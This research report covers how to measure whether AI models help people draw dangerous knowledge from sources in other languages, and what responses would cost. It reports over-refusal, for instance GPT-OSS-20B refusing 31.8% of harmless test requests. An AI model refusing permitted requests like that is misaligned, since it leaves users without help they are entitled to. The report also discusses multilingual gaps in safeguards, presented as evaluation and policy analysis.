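| | English sources only | Sources in all languages | Gain from wider sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 20% | 28% | 8 points |
| Model | 45% | 60% | 15 points |

People with a model and all the sources succeed 40 percentage points more often than people with neither. Wider sources alone account for 8 of those points (28 − 20), and the model alone accounts for 25 (45 − 20). The remaining 7 appear only when people have both:

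(60 − 45) − (28 − 20) = 7

Only these 7 points measure the cross-lingual effect, which is how much more a person gains from foreign sources with a model than with ordinary tools. A study that compared only the 20% group with the 60% group would find a gain of 40 points, and attributing all of it to cross-lingual aggregation would overstate the effect almost sixfold.

The result also depends on whether researchers compare success rates by subtracting or dividing. Foreign sources add 15 percentage points to the success rate of people with a model and 8 points to that of people without one, so they help people with a model more when measured by subtraction. They help them slightly less when measured by division, because they multiply the success rate by 1.33 with a model and by 1.4 without one. Both calculations are correct, but subtraction is usually more useful for safety because it gives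 the number of additional people who succeed, here 7 in every 100. Researchers should choose the measure before they see the data so that they can't pick the one that supports the conclusion they prefer.

### Choosing a fair baseline

The group with all the sources but no model needs translation software. Without it, the group's success rate might stay at 20%, and the calculation would give a cross-lingual effect of 15 points instead of 7.

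Deciding which version of that software to allow is harder. McCaslin and colleagues note that search engines increasingly include AI, which can give the control group some of the help that the study is meant to measure. Some researchers therefore restrict the control group to the kind of online resources available in 2023. This makes the comparison cleaner, but translation tools from 2023 may be worse than those available now. Researchers can use the 2023 baseline to measure how much AI has changed since then, or a current one to measure what a model adds today.

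Restricting a model to English is also difficult. Researchers can limit its searches to English pages, but it may still recall facts that it learned from text in other languages during training. Any help from those facts would count towards the 25 points for the model alone, so the study would probably understate the cross-lingual effect. Researchers could avoid this by using facts newer than the model's training data, as Ki and colleagues did.

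### How many people it would take

The required number of people in each group, *n*, is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + p₃(1 − p₃) + p₄(1 − p₄)] / d²

The four values of *p* are the success rates in the four groups, and *d* is the effect that researchers want to detect, with both written as decimals. The figure 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% level, which accepts a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. The figure 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* if it exists. With the invented rates:

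n = 7.85 × (0.160 + 0.202 + 0.248 + 0.240) / 0.07² ≈ 1,360

The study would therefore need about 5,440 people, more than any of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners. Those studies had between under 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Even with 5,440 people, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so a measured effect of 7 points would be compatible with a true effect of anywhere from 2 to 12 points.

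The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 participants, enough for about 38 in each of four groups. A study of that size could reliably detect only an effect of about 42 points or more, which is larger than the entire 40-point gain in the example. If it measured an effect of 7 points, the 95% interval would run from about −22 to 36. Researchers could conclude almost nothing from that result or from a finding of no significant effect.

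Detecting the benefit of the model alone is much easier. Two groups of about 51 people each would be enough to detect the increase from 20% to 45%.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises that testing how two factors interact takes about four times the sample needed to test the effect of one. This rule assumes the interaction is the same size as the single effect. In the example, a model raises success by 28.5 points on average across both kinds of source, about four times the 7-point interaction. The required sample also grows with the square of that ratio, so the study needs about 66 times as many people to detect the interaction as to detect the model's average effect. The same guidelines recommend a 0.5% significance level for new claims about AI, which would raise the requirement to about 2,300 people per group.

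The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took the full attention of four people for more than a year, according to an account by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. At the same average cost per participant, a study of 5,440 people would cost about $68 million. The real figure should be much lower, because most of the trial's costs were fixed and a study of written tasks wouldn't need a laboratory. According to the account, skilled staff, especially people who can run the operation, are a bigger obstacle than money.

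### Ways to make the study smaller

Each participant could do several tasks under different conditions. If everyone did 16 tasks, four under each condition, 340 people would provide 1,360 attempts per condition. The computer-based biology study used a similar design for most of its written questions. The calculation treats attempts by the same person as independent, which they won't quite be. People also remember what they learn, so someone who discovers from a model that Portuguese repairers publish spring measurements can search for them in Portuguese after losing access to the model.

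Researchers could also choose tasks that are almost impossible without foreign documents. If this tripled the effect to 21 points, about 150 people in each group would be enough. But the result would apply only to tasks of that kind. If one in ten real tasks depended on foreign documents this much and the rest didn't at all, the average effect would be about 2 points. Nobody has measured that share for dangerous capabilities, so a large effect on specially chosen tasks would be easy to misread.

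A simpler option is to give everyone a model and vary only the sources. Detecting the increase from 45% to 60% would take about 170 people in each of two groups. The study couldn't separate what the model added from what translation software would have added. The 15-point gain would still be a useful upper limit on the cross-lingual effect, unless foreign sources make people without a model do worse. If the gain were only 2 points, there would be little reason to pay for the full study.

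### Cheaper evidence

Testing models without people costs less still, since researchers can repeat a test hundreds of times with English documents and again with documents in several languages. Lu and colleagues made nearly this comparison, using translated documents. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends running several attempts per question and using a power calculation to decide how many questions to ask. It also recommends developing prompts on one set of questions and reporting results on another, so that the prompts aren't tailored to the questions behind the reported results.

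Such tests fill only the bottom row of the earlier table. They can show that a model does better with more sources, but not how well people would do with search and translation software. A model's own score is also a poor guide to what a beginner would achieve with it. METR points out that trials with people may instead underestimate what users will achieve once they have more practice or better tools, because the trials measure the model's ability and the users' skill with it together.

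Web access creates another difficulty because a model might find a test's answers online, or an English page that the researchers didn't know about. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends turning off internet access where it isn't essential, but finding foreign sources is a large part of what a language study would test. A fixed collection of documents, like the one that Lu and colleagues used, is a reasonable compromise, though it makes the search easier than it would be on the open web. Researchers also need to check automated graders against human experts in each language, since grading errors could look like differences in ability.

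Logs like those from the existing trials are another inexpensive form of evidence. If they show that almost nobody used foreign-language sources, searching in other languages probably contributed little to that task.

A high count would be harder to interpret, because a participant may open a Japanese page and then find the same fact in English, or a model may cite a foreign-language source for something it already knew. Logs also don't record what the model recalls from foreign-language text without searching.

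One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that companies could learn from phased product releases. If a company gave better multilingual search to some users before others for purely technical reasons, researchers could compare the two groups without recruiting anyone. But companies often stage releases by country, in which case the groups would differ in language, location and much else. Results from ordinary users' tasks are also weak evidence of whether someone could do dangerous work.

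### What could distort the result

Translated test documents are convenient because the facts stay the same in every language. The Frontier Model Forum warns that translation produces unnatural phrasing and shifts in meaning, and leaves out anything without an English equivalent. As in the test by Lu and colleagues, translated text may also be easier to use than documents written for local readers, which would overstate how well models use foreign sources. Documents originally written in other languages avoid these problems, but some of their facts may also be available in English. A study could use both kinds to check whether the choice affects the results.

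A test is contaminated if the model saw its questions during training, because the model may then remember answers instead of working them out. The Frontier Model Forum says that contamination is harder to detect across languages, because many multilingual tests are translations of older English ones. A model that saw the English version might do well on every translation. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping questions private and replacing them regularly.

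The other kind of contamination occurs when people in the control group secretly use AI. Suppose a tenth of the people with all the sources but no model do this and succeed as often as those given the model. Their group's rate would rise from 28% to about 31%, and if nobody else cheated, the measured cross-lingual effect would fall from 7 points to about 4. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested lending participants restricted laptops, monitoring AI use, and letting people admit to cheating afterwards without penalty so that researchers could exclude their results.

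Participants who read several languages can badly distort the results of a small study. Suppose four of the 38 people with all the sources but no model can read the crucial document and always succeed. The group's success rate would rise from 28% to about 36%, a bigger change than the effect under study. Researchers could test everyone's languages in advance and spread the multilingual participants evenly across the groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the same procedure for expertise and experience with AI. Excluding multilingual people would be simpler, but the study would then provide no evidence about a team whose members read several languages.

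Instructions can also give away part of the answer, since telling one group that it may use foreign sources hints that they are worth using. The Livermore managers communicated with their physicists only in writing because they worried about giving similar hints. Researchers could give every group the same instructions and limit some participants' search tools to English results.

The model may change during a long study. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model refused more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If an update improved the model in only some languages, researchers could mistake the improvement for an effect of the sources. They could avoid this if the developer agreed to keep one version available throughout the study.

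### Keeping test items secure

Harmless tasks avoid most of the danger but make the results less certain. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a harmless substitute may not match the steps of the dangerous task it stands for. A camera repair task can show whether people combine documents across languages, but not whether the relevant documents exist for a weapon or how hard they would be to use. More realistic tasks have to be closer to sensitive subjects, which makes the test items themselves a risk.

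Working in several languages increases the risk of leaks because more people and systems handle each item. An English test might involve only an author and a reviewer, while a version in ten languages could add ten translators, a translation service and a grading platform. The Frontier Model Forum's concern about leaks applies to any of these that nobody has vetted for such material. For example, pasting an item into a public translation website would give the text to an outside company. Developers therefore need vetted translators and approved software before translation begins.

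Some items may also need legal review. According to the Frontier Model Forum, test prompts and the technical content behind them may fall under the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations and Export Administration Regulations, or similar export controls elsewhere. These rules can limit who may see an item in each country. The native speaker best qualified to check a translation may live abroad and not be legally allowed to read it. Legal review might come too late if it follows translation, but a review at the start could establish which items can be shared abroad and which need a qualified domestic reviewer.

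Publishing the results raises a similar problem. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to consider withholding safety-critical datasets, findings that could help malicious users, and test questions that might end up in training data. Results by language could help malicious users if they showed in which language a model gave the most help with a sensitive subject. But readers need those results to judge whether testing only in English is enough.

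McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including its statement in the public report. For a language study, the public version could give the overall cross-lingual effect, its margin of error, the number of languages and the tools available to the control group. The independent body could check the results for each language and confirm that the public summary was fair. Other researchers would have to trust that check because they couldn't repeat the analysis. For camera repairs and other plainly harmless tasks, researchers could publish the full results by language and withhold only the questions they planned to reuse.

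## What responses are proposed, and what would they cost?

Nobody has measured how much cross-lingual aggregation adds to uplift, so companies and governments have to choose responses without knowing the size of the problem. Some proposals extend safeguards to more languages, some control physical materials, and others limit the information. They act at different points in the five-link chain from non-English knowledge to added danger.

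| Response | Where it acts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and safety training in more languages | Whether safeguards miss the combined help | Scarce experts and more refusals of harmless requests |
| Screening of DNA orders | After the whole chain, when someone tries to obtain material | Checks on suppliers and customers |
| Limits on research, publication or training data | Whether useful knowledge exists and whether models learn it | Lost research and less access to it |

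### Choosing which languages to test

No developer can test all of the world's more than 7,000 languages in depth, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests sorting them into three tiers. High-priority languages would get full coverage of a model's capabilities, and additional languages would get basic coverage. Low-resource languages would get a minimum standard of safety and some targeted research. Developers would choose the high-priority languages by number of speakers, presence of likely attackers, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources. Tests of deliberate attempts to defeat safeguards would cover more languages than the other tests.

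The brief doesn't specify how many languages belong in each tier or what a model must do to meet the safety floor, so two developers could follow it and test very different things.

The Forum's top-tier criteria don't include how much technical literature a language has. The amount of literature matters most when someone writes in English and benefits from documents in other languages. A developer could add that criterion, but would have to keep the resulting list private.

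Staffing is the main cost. A developer that wants two native-speaking specialists per language in each of five domains (the four CBRN domains and cyber) would need 100 people for ten languages, if nobody covers more than one domain or language. The Forum suggests that national AI safety institutes could bring these specialists together and provide secure facilities.

### The New Delhi commitments

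In February 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and several Indian companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*, one pledge concerns tracking how people adopt AI, and the other, how well models perform across languages and cultures. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes both as voluntary. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the requirement for multilingual evaluations "clear, albeit nonbinding".

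The language pledge could raise or lower risk. According to the Forum, it recognises the need for both stronger multilingual abilities and better evaluations. Evaluations can reveal weak safeguards, but a model that reads more languages well can also combine information from more of them. A company could also test how well its model answers school questions in an under-represented language and learn nothing about the model's CBRN safeguards.

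### Safety training in dozens of languages

Developers can also train models to refuse harmful requests in more languages. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested a way to produce the training examples with little human labour. They began with 2,500 harmful English requests and used one model to write the examples and another to check them:

1. The first model replaced the words that made a request harmful with blanks, which left a template.
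2. It translated the template.
3. It filled the blanks with harmful or harmless words, and sometimes with local names and institutions.

For example, "How do I hide ___ from ___?" is harmless if the blanks are "a birthday present" and "my sister", but not if they are "stolen goods" and "the police". Because the two versions are otherwise worded the same, a model's answers to them show whether it has learned to recognise harm or just to refuse anything that sounds suspicious.

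This produced more than a million prompts in 44 languages. Neuwinger and colleagues trained four small open models on part of this set, first on examples of good answers and then on comparisons between the model's own answers. They tested the models on a separate set of requests in 60 languages. The table shows averages across languages, before and after both stages of training.

| Model | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests | School mathematics score |
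|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |

Unsafe answers became less common in all four models. Safety improved almost as much in languages absent from the training set as in those it included, so developers may not need examples in every language to raise the minimum level of safety across languages.

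The loss of mathematical skill is a serious drawback. The researchers suspect that the general-purpose examples they mixed into the training partly caused it, and that the first stage changed the models too much. A better mixture might avoid much of the loss, but they haven't shown that it would.

A model graded all the answers, which is a weakness because the automated grader in the Singapore-led exercise often disagreed with people. But two graders from another model family supported the direction of the main results on a sample of 5,000 answers.

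### Refusing harmless requests

Neuwinger and colleagues also measured over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, in larger open models that they had not retrained. In the 60-language test, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B each gave unsafe answers to only 0.4% of translated harmful requests, but GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8% of the harmless ones and Qwen3.5-27B refused 3.5%. A model can therefore be safe on such a test without refusing as many harmless requests as GPT-OSS-20B did, though Qwen3.5-27B refused 17.0% of them in the 44-language test.

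Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals than the test did, because its harmless requests closely resemble harmful ones. Some of the refusals may also have been correct. When native or fluent speakers with safety expertise checked a sample in 11 languages, they agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

These headline figures are averages, so they don't show which languages have the most over-refusal. An average of 6% across 60 languages could mean 6% in every language, or 2% in fifty of them and 26% in the other ten. There is some reason to expect an uneven pattern, because one hate speech filter described earlier raised the most false alarms in the language where it also missed the most harm. Making that filter stricter would burden the speakers it already served worst.

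Even a modest rise in over-refusal can affect many people, because harmless requests greatly outnumber harmful ones. If one in every 1,000 suspicious-sounding requests is actually harmful, the training described above would make Olmo-3-7B give 186 fewer unsafe answers per million such requests and refuse about 171,000 more harmless ones. That is roughly 900 extra refusals for each unsafe answer prevented, which might be worthwhile to prevent help with a weapon but would not be to prevent rude jokes. Developers therefore have a reason to apply their strictest filters only to the most dangerous subjects.

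### Screening DNA orders

Companies make DNA to order for research and medicine. When they screen an order, they check who the customer is and compare the requested sequence with sequences linked to dangerous organisms or toxins. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, call synthesis the key chokepoint because it turns a digital sequence into physical material. The order looks the same whether the customer learned about the sequence from an English textbook, a foreign journal or an AI model.

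Screening can reduce a model's marginal risk even if the information has already spread. Suppose 10 in 1,000 malicious people could write a workable plan without a model and 30 could with one. If everyone with a plan could carry it out, the model would add 20 successes. If screening stopped 80% of those with plans, whether or not they had used the model, 2 people would succeed without the model and 6 with it, so the model would add only 4 successes.

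The US government issued a new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and DNA-making machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders, verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

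The earlier US framework relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. Under the new one, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and check screening systems against them, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

The main gap is that the policy doesn't bind privately funded buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Bills in both chambers of Congress would cover more of the market. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a US think tank that helped organise the letter. Mandatory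 screening would put most of the work on another industry, so AI companies give up little by supporting it. But leaders of American DNA manufacturers, which would have to do that work, also signed.

A proposed European Union law would make screening compulsory for every seller, but Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that ministers held only their first debate on it in June 2026. British guidance is voluntary, though The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reports that ministers are considering legislation.

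*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide can be publicly identified as screening. Others may screen without saying so. Mehta and Hopkins think US rules could apply to roughly half of the world's orders, because foreign suppliers want American customers.

Screening appears to be worth its cost. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefit for every £1 spent. The benefit estimate is uncertain because it depends on how many attacks screening would prevent. Funding is a more immediate problem. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a news story in *Science*, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University is unsure whether NIST will get the money it needs. Kevin Esvelt of the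 Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes the new US policy but expects it to create a lot of work for biosafety officers.

DNA screening also does nothing about chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, or about cyberattacks. Even for biological threats, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University calls it one tool among many, and she wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation. Like screening, those measures would help regardless of what language an attacker's information came from.

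### Limiting information at its source

Another approach is to prevent dangerous knowledge from reaching models or the public. In July 2026, the US government announced a policy on high-risk life-science research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, saying that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue". Preventing such research acts before there are findings to translate or combine. But it can't withdraw papers already published, and one government has limited influence over research that others fund.

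One country's limits on publication also don't bind other countries. Soviet authorities let a publisher print Ufimtsev's book on radio waves, and an American rule against publishing such work would not have stopped them. An effective rule would require countries to agree on what is dangerous and find reviewers who could recognise it in each language. The reviewers would also have to judge harmless papers by what someone might combine them with, which would invite claims that can't be checked, like those agencies have made about mosaics of harmless information.

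A developer can filter its own training data without any international agreement, but this doesn't affect other developers' models. Filtering may also remove useful science. The English term list in *Deep Ignorance* flagged many irrelevant documents, and a hastily translated list could do worse. The loss would matter more in a language with few technical documents.

### Who gains from multilingual access

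Scientists who don't work in English have the most to gain from translation and synthesis. By Pradier and colleagues' count for 2023, a researcher who reads only English can't read about 14.5% of papers, while one who reads only Portuguese can't read at least 85.5%. Good translation would open up about six times as many papers to the Portuguese reader as to the English reader.

Many scientists who work in other languages also read English, so this comparison overstates the typical gain. Still, Amano and colleagues found that even some people who wrote national biodiversity reports had trouble with English sources. English speakers benefit too, because English-only searches miss useful evidence in conservation and occasionally in medicine.

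These benefits depend on the same abilities that worry safety researchers. A model finds, translates and compares foreign papers in the same way whether they are about owls or weapons. A developer that doubted its safeguards in some language could switch off web search or technical help in that language. This would reduce one risk, but most of the people affected would be students, doctors and engineers who have fewer alternatives than English speakers.

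### Acting now or waiting for evidence

Part of the case for acting now is that research takes time. A study that could isolate the effect of language might need thousands of participants, and the models it tested would probably be out of date before it finished. Some decisions are also hard to undo. Developers can't recall a model that people have downloaded, though they can loosen a filter later.

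One reason to wait is that the effect may be small. Free software already translates documents, and models are still poor at finding foreign-language ones. Specialists who spend a year writing tests in ten languages would also have less time to fix known weaknesses in English. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* warns that excessive regulation could slow biomedical research, but also that weak regulation could permit catastrophic misuse.

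The choice is easier for some measures than for others, because some would be useful even if language turned out to add nothing:

expected net benefit = G + p × L − C

Here *G* is the benefit that doesn't depend on a cross-lingual effect, *L* is the extra benefit if that effect is large, *p* is the chance that it is large, and *C* is the cost. If the British estimate is roughly right, *G* for DNA screening is about 3.5 times *C*, so the case for acting doesn't depend on *p*. Multilingual safety training also has a substantial *G*, because it reduces unsafe answers on many subjects for people who use the languages it covers. Whether *G* exceeds *C* for this training depends on how much over-refusal and lost skill developers can avoid.

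Restricting translation or multilingual search, by contrast, has little *G*, so its value depends almost entirely on *p* and *L*, which nobody has measured. The case for restriction needs some evidence about *p*, which the logs from existing uplift trials could help to provide. Without that evidence, the argument that a catastrophic *L* justifies restriction even if *p* is tiny would also justify suppressing almost any technical publication.
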